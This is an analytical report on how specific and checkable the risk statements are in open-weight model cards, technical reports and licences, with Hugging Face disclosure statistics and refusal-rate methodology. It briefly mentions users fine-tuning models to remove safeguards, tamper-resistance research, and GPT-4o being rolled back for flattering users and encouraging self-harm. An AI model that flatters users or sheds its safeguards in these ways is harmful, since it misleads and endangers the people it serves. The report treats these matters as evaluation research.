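# How specific and checkable the risk statements in open-weight AI model releases are

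## What does an open-weight release say about risk, and where does it say it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine what output it produces from a given input. Developers who publish weights usually publish documents with them, and many of these documents contain risk statements, meaning sentences about a hazard, a limitation, a safety test or a safeguard (a measure meant to reduce harm). Examples include a warning that the model invents facts, a score on a safety test, a list of forbidden uses, and a line about training the model to refuse certain requests. Some risk statements are much more useful to a reader than others, partly because of the kind of document they appear in.

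### What the developer hands over

Most people use AI models through a company's service. They type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an API (a channel by which one program calls another). The company keeps the weights, runs the model on its own machines and returns the answer. When a company publishes the weights, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US telecommunications agency, anyone who has them can retrain the model on new data, with much less money and skill than it takes to train one from scratch, and can run it on a private computer without sending the developer anything. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want that privacy, but it also means the developer can't see what they, or anyone else, do with the model.

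A model can have open weights without being open source. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open models come without their training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. But none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla reviewed included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outsider with the weights can measure how a model behaves, but can't check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous virology from the training data unless the data is released too.

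### Five kinds of document

Downloaders tend to see the model card first, because hosting sites display it on the model's page. It describes the model's uses, training, test results and limits, and its risk statements tend to be short. Chae and colleagues studied the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main hosting site. They found that safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing the test behind them, the failures the developer saw, or the conditions under which the safeguards fail.

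A technical report is a longer paper by the developer, and often the only place where the developer describes its tests. It is also the natural place to describe safeguards built in during training. Model cards seldom include that much detail, which makes these safeguards harder to compare. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) discuss why removing hazardous biology from training data worked in several projects but failed in one test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They write that a precise comparison was difficult, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filtering took.

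Developers use release notes and announcements to explain what is new and, sometimes, why they thought the model was safe to publish. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post about the company's 2026 models Inkling and Inkling-Small, is an unusually full example. The company describes its own tests for dangerous knowledge and misuse, and names four outside organisations that tested Inkling before release. It also reports an experiment in which its staff fine-tuned (further trained) both models to comply with harmful requests and then measured what they could do. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose. Because this information is in a blog post, someone who goes straight to the download page may never read it.

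An acceptable use policy lists the uses a developer forbids. The list identifies hazards, but readers can't tell from a ban on writing malware whether the model is good at writing it. Developers put these policies in different places. Chae and colleagues report that Meta includes the policy for its Llama models in the licence, while Google keeps a separate policy for Gemma and refers to it in the model card. Alibaba also has a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in the model cards or licence terms, so someone downloading a model could follow every link provided and not learn that the policy exists.

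The licence sets out what the recipient may legally do and who bears liability. Of the five documents, it usually contains the least information about a particular model's hazards, since many developers adopt a standard software licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences grant broad rights to everyone, and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source rules out restrictions by field of use. Chae and colleagues therefore argue that a permissive licence conflicts with a list of forbidden uses, and that the licence often prevails. They add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only by following a hyperlink. DeepSeek avoids the conflict for some of its models by attaching use restrictions to its own licence, but its distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger one) carry the MIT licence together with the terms of the base model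 each started from.

### From a two-page record to a text file

Model cards were meant to remedy a failure in commercial face recognition, where companies had put systems to use before it came to light that they made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, in nine sections running from basic details to caveats. The core of the proposal was test results broken down by group. One sample card, for a smile detector, shows that its "smiling" verdicts were wrong much more often for older men than for others. Another covers a classifier of toxic comments whose first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did better, and the paper uses this change to argue for updating the card with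 each release.

Under ethical considerations, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks developers to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how large. Where they can't determine this, they are asked to write that they considered it and don't know. The paper also calls for public test data so that others can verify the figures. It acknowledges that a card is only as accurate as its maker is honest, and doubts that cards can soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. The risk prompt was probably easier to answer for the paper's own examples, which were narrow classifiers. A smile detector has one task and can fail at it in only a few ways. There is no such short list for a general language model, so a developer filling in "risks and harms" for one can write almost anything.

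Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, and most open-weight developers now encounter the site's version of the card. According to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. (Nvidia, the chipmaker that Huang runs, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).) Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the card is a text file called README.md in the model's folder, with a block of machine-readable data at the top for things like language and licence. The site displays whatever the uploader has put in the file.

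Hugging Face introduced an updated model card template in 2022 with its *Model Card Guidebook*, which Mitchell co-wrote, and explains how to fill it in in the *Annotated Model Card Template*. The template has a section called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". It defines a bias as a stereotype or a skew in performance against some group, a risk as a socially relevant issue that the model might cause, and a limitation as a likely way for the model to fail. The section's prompt asks only for known or foreseeable issues, and no longer for their likelihood, their magnitude or who would be affected, all of which Mitchell and colleagues had asked for in 2018. A later, optional field for a "societal impact assessment" asks whether the developer tested the model for risks such as violent content or sexual imagery made without consent, and what the results were. An answer to that would come much closer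 to something a reader could check.

The risk section is not marked optional, but in practice it is optional too. In its tutorial *Building a model card*, Hugging Face tells uploaders that cards are "not a requirement" and that they may leave sections out, though it recommends filling in as many as they can. The laws that Chae and colleagues review require mainly the developers of the very largest models to disclose safety risks. In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, Hugging Face lists limitations and biases last among six things to cover, and offers a button that fills a new card with placeholder text. Readers do seem to care about the risk section, which ranked second among the parts they look at first in a Hugging Face user study. Writers found it the hardest or longest part to write, which is perhaps unsurprising, since the template recommends a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist for the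 bias and risk entries.

*The Model Openness Framework*, a 2024 scheme for grading how complete a release is, makes a similar distinction. It requires a card to carry an open licence but only recommends that the card cover risks and mitigations.

### Why the documents carry more weight when the weights are public

A company that runs its own model can control risk by means other than documents. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI offers as a service. OpenAI updated it in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way, because the model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can delete the files from the site, or from the start release them only to people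 who accept certain conditions, but neither step affects copies people have already downloaded. Mistral once published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA notes, however, that the largest and most heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take something down is more likely to succeed.

Releasing the weights also limits monitoring. A service provider can check who its customers are, look for misuse in the traffic and close accounts. It can also put filters around the model that block dangerous requests or answers. An open-weight developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but users can switch it off with no effort. They can also weaken or remove safeguards inside the model, such as its training to refuse, by training the downloaded model further. Casper and colleagues report that people have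 made thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Thinking Machines accepts that its own release has this weakness and treats refusals as something an open-weight developer cannot rely on. Closed models are not necessarily safe either, since users trick them into giving forbidden answers too, as NTIA acknowledges. But a closed model's developer can respond to such misuse after release, while an open-weight developer has few ways to do so.

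A derivative model is a fine-tuned, merged or compressed version of someone else's model. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news item on Hugging Face's autumn figures, people have built more than 170,000 derivatives on Qwen alone. Each derivative gets its own folder on the site, without the original model's card, and its maker may or may not write a new one. The uploader can name the base model in a field in the data block, and a reader who wants the original warnings has to follow that link.

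Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees across 1.86 million models. One tree starts with an IBM model and runs to 147 models over five generations. They found that model cards get shorter from parent to child and rely more often on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also drift from restrictive towards permissive terms, sometimes departing from the original developer's terms, so use restrictions can disappear. The study measured whole cards, not risk sections separately, so warnings may survive the shortening better than the rest, though that would be a little surprising. People do use models far from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original.

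### What a reader might want from a risk statement

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would let people choosing a model compare candidates on their likely harms as well as their performance, which requires comparable risk statements. Thinking Machines writes that Inkling performed in line with other open-weight models on the company's internal safety tests. This comparison is relevant, but a reader who wants to know whether Inkling refuses fewer dangerous requests than a particular rival needs both models' scores on the same test.

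Other readers have already chosen a model and want to add their own protections. A company that builds a product on downloaded weights has to supply the filters and monitoring that a service provider would otherwise run, and it can only do this well if it knows where the model fails. Mitchell and colleagues suggested sample warnings that include "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). An engineer can easily act on that warning by rejecting short texts, but can't do the same with a warning that the model may sometimes produce harmful output. For an open-weight model, the engineer also needs to know which safeguards are in the weights and which ones the developer applies only in its own hosted version.

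Finally, a reader may want to hold the developer to account. Mitchell and colleagues list, among the people a model card should serve, those whom a model affects and who might use the card to seek a remedy. Open weights make this easier because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the developer's test on the same model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But the developer must first have made a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, and someone must be responsible for that claim. Responsibility is less clear for derivatives. If a derivative of a derivative causes harm, the original developer can correctly reply that its tests concerned a different model, while the person who made the derivative may have published no tests.

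## What makes a risk statement specific enough to check?

Risk statements in model releases fall into four levels. A statement is *absent* if the release documents contain nothing about the hazard. It is *generic* if it would be just as true in another model's card. It is *specific* if it names a hazard together with a condition, result or safeguard that belongs to this model. It is *checkable* if it is specific and also gives enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test and find the statement wrong. For example, Thinking Machines wrote that Inkling performed in line with other open-weight models on the company's internal safety tests. This is more informative than a warning that the model might cause harm, but it is at best specific, because nobody without those tests could show it to be wrong.

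This report uses these levels only to compare sources that each grade documents differently. No regulator or research group uses them.

The scale doesn't measure accuracy. "May generate harmful content" is useless because it is true of every language model. A checkable statement has enough detail for someone to find out whether it is false. Research on tampering (changing a downloaded model so that its safeguards weaken) has examples. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack such defences, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. The units differ, since one step can use several examples, but the claims were specific enough for other researchers to test.

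The scale rates each statement separately, so it also doesn't measure how complete a document is. A model card could contain a checkable result on toxic language and nothing on cyberattacks.

### The details a test result needs

For a test result to be checkable, the developer has to give:

1. the hazard, defined narrowly enough to settle which answers count as harmful;
2. the exact model version, with any filter or system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that was active;
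3. the prompts or the dataset, including any changes to a public one;
4. the number of prompts, and of answers to each;
5. the wording around each prompt and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words;
6. who or what judged the answers, and by what rule;
7. the result, with its uncertainty;
8. a comparison, for example with an earlier version;
9. what the developer did not test.

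Most of these items also appear in published lists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied that checklist to three developers' reports. The checklist also covers points outside the nine items, such as what result would prove the developer's conclusion wrong and whether the developer registered that condition in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) names six elements without which a safety test is hard to interpret. One of them is how often the defence makes the model refuse harmless requests. This is worth reporting because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on a test of harmful requests.

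Naming a public dataset is not always enough to make a risk statement checkable. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of o3, which OpenAI tested on ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. OpenAI had made the questions open-ended to make the test harder and more realistic, so someone who ran the published version could not use their score to confirm or contradict OpenAI's.

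The judge matters too, particularly now that developers often use a second language model to grade the first model's answers. Ulurmak and Kurban review evidence that such judges can favour long answers, certain formatting and the output of related models. Refusals usually look different from helpful answers, so a judge that favours bulleted lists could distort a refusal rate without anyone noticing. The developer also has to say what counts as a refusal, because some answers open with a disclaimer and then give the instructions anyway.

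Developers have a good reason to withhold some of these details, because a list of well-made questions about pathogens could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer share the sensitive parts with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers still couldn't repeat the test, but they wouldn't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

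### From a disclaimer to a test result

No experiment could contradict the disclaimer "may generate harmful content", which Chae and colleagues criticise. Even if a model refuses all of a million harmful requests in a test, it may still generate harmful content.

A sample entry in the template that Chae and colleagues propose comes close to a second version: "refuses 95% of direct harmful requests". This is specific. The figure belongs to one model, and the word "direct" tells an engineer that the claim doesn't extend to requests dressed up as fiction. But suppose an outsider tries some harmful requests and the model refuses only 80% of them. The developer can reply that its own requests were different, or that it counted partial answers as refusals, and nobody could settle the matter. (Chae and colleagues do ask for the size of the test set, the judge and the date in separate fields below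 the entry.)

A checkable version, for an invented model, might read:

> Example-8B-Instruct version 1.1, with no system prompt and no filter, refused 950 of 1,000 direct requests for help with fraud, malware or violence (95%; 95% Wilson interval 93.5% to 96.2%). The file requests.csv contains the prompts, all in English, exactly as the model received them. The model answered each once, at temperature 0.7 with random seed 1. Two people read every answer and counted it as a refusal only if it contained no usable help. They agreed on 97% of answers, and a third person settled the rest. Version 1.0 refused 900 of the same requests. Version 1.1 also refused 30 of 1,000 harmless requests on similar subjects. The developer did not test role-play, longer conversations, other languages or fine-tuned copies.

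This is seven sentences longer than the disclaimer, and a developer that had really run the test would already know everything in it.

The interval shows how far the result might be off through the luck of which prompts the developer happened to pick. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* prompts, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

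where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 95 refusals in 100 prompts this gives about 88.8% to 97.8%. For 950 in 1,000 it gives about 93.5% to 96.2%, which is less than a third as wide. Both developers could print "95%" on their cards. If an outsider then drew up 1,000 new requests of the same kind and the model refused 89% of them, the second developer would have some explaining to do, while the first could say that the figure was within its range.

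A simpler textbook formula works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it gives an interval of zero width when a model gets every item right, so 100 refusals in 100 would imply that the model always refuses. Wilson's formula gives 96.3% to 100%. In their simulations with 100 questions, textbook intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The gap is larger on smaller tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that with 15 yes-or-no items, a standard interval of this sort contained the true value only 72% of the time, while Wilson's did so about 96% of the time.

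Even a correctly calculated confidence interval applies only to the kind of situation tested. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how models respond to one fictional scenario, gives Wilson intervals for its results and warns that they don't extend to other scenarios. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. If a developer writes 50 requests and rewords each one 20 times, the resulting 1,000 prompts provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate requests would. Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual intervals fail on small tests with related questions like these, and recommend methods that account for the grouping.

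A rate of 95% can also describe two different models. In one, 50 of the 1,000 requests always get through and the rest never do. In the other, every request has a one-in-twenty chance of getting through each time, so a user who sends the same request twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one harmful answer. A test with one answer per prompt, like the invented one above, can't distinguish them.

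Real models seem to vary a good deal in how they respond to the same prompt from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, the responses to between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Some of these changes will cancel out in an overall rate, but if a developer reports a single run without its settings, an outsider trying to repeat it has to guess them.

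The wording around a prompt could matter as much. Ulurmak and Kurban cite work by Sclar and colleagues in which small format changes moved one model's accuracy on tests of ability by up to 76 percentage points. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a similar effect on safety tests as unproven.

### A limitation and a safeguard

The same steps work for a limitation. "The model may produce inaccurate information" is generic, while "The model often invents court cases when a user asks for precedents" is specific. To make the second statement checkable, the developer would publish the legal questions, state whether the model could search the web, explain how its staff decided that a case didn't exist, report how many answers contained an invented case, and list the countries whose law it had left out. A specific limitation can be useful without these details, because readers can often act on a warning they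 can't measure. A law firm that reads this one, for example, will look up every citation.

Statements about safeguards are harder to make checkable. "We removed texts on dangerous virology from the training data" is more specific than "we have taken steps to make the model safe," but readers also want to know whether the removal worked. A checkable statement would report the model's score on a named set of virology questions, next to the score of a similar model trained on the unfiltered data.

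With open weights, the developer also has to report the score after tampering, since anyone can try to put the knowledge back. A claim that a model is "resistant to fine-tuning" means little unless it states the kind and number of training examples the testers used and the training settings they tried. Casper and colleagues note that a defence can hold against one attack and fail against another, and that researchers measure the attacker's effort in several units, including steps, tokens and computing power. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer could therefore report the cost of the cheapest successful attack, which would be easier to interpret than a number of steps.

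### How researchers grade disclosure

The surveys of release documents use other scales, and how much they find depends partly on the scale. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) calls a topic "detailed" if the documents give substantive, specific information about it, "mentioned" if they cover it superficially, and "absent" if they don't cover it. Casper and colleagues recorded only the length of what developers wrote about each of five kinds of safeguard, from no mention, through one to three sentences and a paragraph, to a dedicated section or paper. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scores reports on seven subjects, such as bias, privacy and energy use, from 0 to 3. A vague mention earns 1, a concrete result without much method earns 2, and enough detail to understand or reproduce the evaluation earns 3.

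None of these teams designed its rubric for refusal tests, but their definitions can be stretched to the worked example:

| Statement | Four-level scale | Mamirov and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May generate harmful content" | generic | mentioned | 1–3 sentences | 1 |
| Two pages on the developer's commitment to safety, with no test | generic | mentioned | dedicated section | 0 or 1 |
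| "Refuses 95% of direct harmful requests" | specific | probably detailed | 1–3 sentences | 2 |
| The full statement for the invented model | checkable | detailed | paragraph | 3 |

The two empty pages rank highest by length. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their table "does not analyze substance" and that a safeguard may exist even if it isn't mentioned. Some of the paragraphs they counted under safe training data were about safety training at a later stage, which is a different and probably less durable safeguard. Length is quick to record and hard to dispute, but it doesn't measure whether a reader learned anything.

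The labels that Mamirov and colleagues use take account of substance, but a bare percentage and a repeatable test can both count as detailed. Three language models assign the labels by majority vote, which kept the cost of grading 50 models under $3. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that agreement among model judges doesn't replace checking them against people. The labels then feed into a weighted score for the whole release, in which a description of the model's architecture can earn four points out of a hundred, the same as its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). A developer that says nothing about a hazard can therefore make up the points by writing well about something else.

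The scores of Reuel and colleagues come closest to the four-level scale, and they are fairly consistent. Two people who independently graded the same 390 items gave the same score to 85% of them. But the top score of 3 requires a report that a reader can understand "and/or" reproduce, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone could repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues also assessed only whether developers reported an evaluation, not how good it was.

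Reuel and colleagues give a developer that writes "we did not test this" a 0, the same as one that says nothing. This is odd, because Mitchell and colleagues had asked for such admissions in 2018 and a company choosing a model would want to know. The rule made no difference to the scores, because Reuel and colleagues found no such admissions.

Counting keywords is cruder than any of these. The list Chae and colleagues used for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's coding capabilities would count as mentioning those hazards. Keyword counts can suggest which cards don't mention a risk, but a match may have nothing to do with risk.

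### What outsiders can check when the weights are public

A test of a closed service is hard to repeat because the company can replace the model behind a name, add a filter or rewrite the system prompt, and outsiders may never learn of it. Results can also depend on how testers access the model. On one measure in *Not the Same Protector*, the interval for Anthropic's Claude was 70% to 95% through the API and 7% to 34% in one of the chat-interface conditions. That was a single scenario with 30 runs per condition, but it shows that a model's name alone may not be enough to specify what was tested.

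An outsider who downloads a model's weights can run the same version a year later, set the temperature and seed, and leave out the filters. They can also fine-tune the model and measure how it then behaves, which most closed services forbid or allow only under supervision. But a tester who uses a compressed copy to save on hardware is, strictly speaking, testing a derivative, and compression can weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues add that some major open-weight developers have licence terms or technical obstacles that discourage even well-meant attempts to break their models' safeguards.

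Open weights help much less with checking claims about how the developer made the model. Suppose a card says that the developer removed all texts on nerve agents from the training data. If the model can't answer questions about nerve agents, the filter may have worked, or the model may be too small to have learned the subject. If it answers them well, it may be drawing on harmless chemistry texts. Statistical methods can estimate whether a model was trained on a particular text, so they might expose a false claim, but finding no trace of the text doesn't confirm the claim, because the method may have missed it. Cryptographers are working on ways to prove that a training run left out certain data, but Casper and colleagues judge that these take far too much computation at present for models with billions of parameters.

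Reuel and colleagues likewise conclude that only developers can report with authority on where their data came from and the working conditions of the people who label it. The same is true of a statement such as "our safety board reviewed the model before release". The statement may be true, and the review may have changed what the company did, but a review leaves nothing in the weights that a downloader could test.

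## How many open models carry a risk statement at all?

In mid-2024, about one in fifty model cards on Hugging Face had a filled-in risk section. In January 2026, three in four of the site's 500 most-downloaded models had what one research team counted as "safety-specific fields". The two counts covered different models and used different definitions of a risk statement, so the difference between them does not measure how much disclosure grew.

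*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was an early large count of the site as it stood in October 2022. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025; OSS is open-source software) and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) each covered the whole site again in the summer of 2024. More recently, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered models with more than 100 downloads, and Chae and colleagues examined the top 500.

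| Source | Data from | Out of | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | a limitations section | 17.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | risk text, placeholders removed | 2.2% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 cards | any risk-related section | 13.9% |
| | | | a section with risk content | 2.1% |
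| | | | a section with unique content | 0.6% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | a safety-risk field | 9.8% |
| | | | a technical-limitations field | 16.7% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | "safety-specific fields" | 75.2% |

### Templates and copies

Rao and colleagues started with 765,973 Hugging Face repositories, each holding one model. Of these, 461,181 had a model card. The team searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety, and found at least one in 64,116.

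Of those 64,116 sections, 54,448 (85%) had nothing substantive in them. In 52,983, the uploader had left Hugging Face's template unchanged. The other 1,465 had no risk content of their own, in some cases because they sent the reader to a related model's card. This can be sensible for a compressed copy of someone else's model, so counting these sections as empty is a little strict, but there are too few of them to matter. The remaining 9,668 cards, 2.1% of the total, had a substantive risk section.

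Someone skimming a model's page can mistake an untouched template for a warning. The filler Chakraborti and colleagues found includes an instruction to users to be aware of the model's risks, biases and limitations, followed by "More information needed for further recommendations." Neither sentence describes a specific risk. Some training tools create a card with this text automatically, so the uploader may never have looked at it.

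Many of the 9,668 filled-in sections on the site, which has almost half a million cards, were copies of each other. Rao and colleagues removed exact duplicates, keeping the most-downloaded card with each text, and had 2,672 cards left. Each text had therefore appeared on between three and four cards on average. The team then used GPT-4o to extract the individual risks, after checking that it agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. The filled-in sections mentioned 37,401 risks, which the team reduced to 2,863 by merging repeats and near-repeats.

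Chakraborti and colleagues got almost the same figure with a different method, which makes it less likely that the 2.1% depends on one team's search terms. On 15 June 2024 they collected 700,072 repositories, excluded those with restricted access, and kept 456,545 that looked ready to use, for example because the page had a button for loading the model. They used a scanner built by Hugging Face staff to detect filled-in sections, then removed known placeholder phrases. They found risk documentation for 2.2% of the models and some kind of evaluation for 15.9%. Only about 0.1% had risk documentation, an evaluation and an estimate of carbon emissions.

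The 2.1% and 2.2% figures match partly by luck, because the two teams used different denominators. Rao and colleagues divided by the number of cards, while Chakraborti and colleagues divided by the number of usable models, with or without a card. But the counts also agree, since 2.2% of 456,545 is about 10,000 models and the other team found 9,668 a month later. The true number in mid-2024 was probably close to that.

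Neither team looked for risk statements outside the model card, so they would miss those of a developer that describes its safety tests only in a technical report. This is unfair to some large companies, but it can't change the overall results much, since most uploaders have no such report. Even among models with more than 100 downloads, Erfan and colleagues found a link to a paper for only 13.5%.

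### Has it got worse since 2022?

Rao and colleagues applied their search to the October 2022 snapshot that Liang and colleagues had used, and reported that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%.

The paper gives the number of 2022 cards with a risk section as 5,546 (17.3% of 32,111) in its account of the method, but as 4,546 (14.2%) in its results. If the lower number is right, the share hardly fell by 2024, when it was 13.9%. The higher number is more likely to be correct, because Liang and colleagues independently found a limitations section in 17.4% of the same cards. But the results section also reports 4,179 sections with content after excluding 367 empty ones, which matches only the lower number.

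The share of cards with a filled-in risk section is more informative than the share with any risk section. It was between 13% and 16% in 2022, depending on which total is right, and 2.1% in 2024. The number of filled-in sections roughly doubled over that period, but the number of cards grew fourteenfold, and most of the new risk sections were blank templates.

Even this exaggerates the decline, because the 2022 sections were mostly copies too. The 4,179 cards with content had only 322 distinct texts, or about thirteen cards per text. Cards with unique risk content were already very rare in 2022, at 1.0% of the total, and their share then fell to 0.6%. The average length of their risk sections fell from 883 characters to 760. Liang and colleagues had also noticed that the share of cards with a limitations section was declining before their snapshot.

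Both counts that covered all of Hugging Face are more than two years old, and the site now has about four times as many models. The later studies cover only the models that people use.

### Popular models are different, up to a point

Unlike gpt-oss or Llama, most repositories on Hugging Face are little-used uploads by individuals. Chakraborti and colleagues found that individuals had uploaded 88% of the usable models, and that only 5.5% were used in any application on the site. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for established models in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were old enough and large enough to qualify, only 66,909 had at least two likes. A missing risk section on one of the others may never have mattered to anyone.

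When researchers leave out this long tail, the share with risk statements rises. In 2022, Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in 17.4% of all cards, 22.1% of the 1,000 most-downloaded and 39.0% of the top 100. They also found that although fewer than half of all models had a card, those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Someone downloading a typical model was therefore much more likely to see a card than the share of models with cards would suggest. (Nobody in these studies worked out what share of downloads came with a filled-in risk section, which would be more useful to know.)

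Erfan and colleagues report safety-risk assessments for 9.8% of models with more than 100 downloads, a share between the two extremes. They were studying AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's components, licence, data and documentation. From 2,942,466 model records, they kept the 97,940 above the download threshold and ran a public tool that reads each model's page and fills in a standard set of fields. The tool found a safety-risk assessment for 9,555 models and technical limitations for 16,393.

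Those percentages are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The tool found no statement of intended use and no ethical considerations in any of the 97,940 models. That can't be right, since Liang and colleagues had analysed many sections on intended use in 2022. The tool evidently misses some text that is on the page, and it may miss safety text as well. It also counts placeholder text as content. It recorded a description for almost every model, but when Erfan and colleagues checked for placeholders, only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. They don't report a similar check on the safety-risk field, so some of the 9,555 may be blank templates. They acknowledge that the presence of a field is weak evidence of its quality and that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear.

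In their sample, uploaders who documented one thing tended to document others. Among models that had a licence, a named dataset and a link to a paper, 28.6% had a safety-risk field, compared with 1.3% of models with none of the three. Chakraborti and colleagues saw the same pattern in 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. Of these, 7.9% had risk documentation. The odds of having it were about two and a half times as high for models that also reported an evaluation, after adjusting for factors such as model size and the size of the developer's team.

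Popularity seems to have much less effect among models that are already popular. Chae and colleagues compared downloads with documentation depth across the top 500 models, using the number of governance-related keywords in each card as the measure of depth. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. The developer was a better predictor, as Meta's and Google's cards contained many more of the keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

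This is consistent with the 2022 figures. All 500 models are near the top of a site with millions, so comparing them with each other can't show how they differ from the rest. Keyword counts are also a noisy measure of depth, and noise of this kind makes a real relationship look weaker. Wu and colleagues studied a wider range of models. Among their 66,909 models, the median card length was 451 words for the most-downloaded tenth and 234 for the bottom four-fifths. But the popular cards also had more code examples and more links to GitHub, so the extra words may have been installation instructions.

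Some popular models may be less likely than average to document risks. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 789 models that had competed on Hugging Face's main leaderboard for language models. Of these, 8.7% documented risks, and higher-scoring models were less likely to do so. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds. In the team's larger sample, models with more likes documented risks more often, but this result is fairly fragile because it appeared only after the team mathematically transformed the number of likes.

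Documentation could also make models popular, rather than popularity leading to documentation. Liang and colleagues tested this by writing detailed cards for 42 well-used models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes to write and was almost 600 words long. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while a comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The team suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in that batch. These mixed results don't settle much, and because the new cards covered everything at once, the experiment can't show whether users cared about the risk section in particular.

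### Where the 75% comes from

Chae and colleagues report that 376 of the 500 models (75.2%) had "safety-specific fields", a surprisingly high share even among popular models. They don't define the term, and Hugging Face cards have no fixed safety field that a researcher could look up. They do describe searching for safety-related keywords in twelve categories based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The 376 are therefore most likely the models whose cards contain at least one of those keywords.

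If so, the number says little about risk. The word "capabilities", which already scores as a mention of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, scores again under information security. "Synthetic" belongs to the category for obscene and abusive content, and any word beginning with "environment" to the one for environmental impact. Consider an invented card that reads:

> This model has excellent coding capabilities. We trained it on synthetic data, and it runs in any Python environment.

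It would score in four of the twelve categories without mentioning a single risk.

The published results suggest that the keyword "capabilities" often caused models to be counted as discussing risks they didn't mention. The two most common categories were information security, with 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, with 256, and only these two have "capabilities" in their keyword lists. Harmful bias came third, with 183. It would be very surprising if more developers wrote about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards than about bias. Rao and colleagues, who extracted actual risks from risk sections, found that discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks developers mentioned, and malicious use of every kind only 4%.

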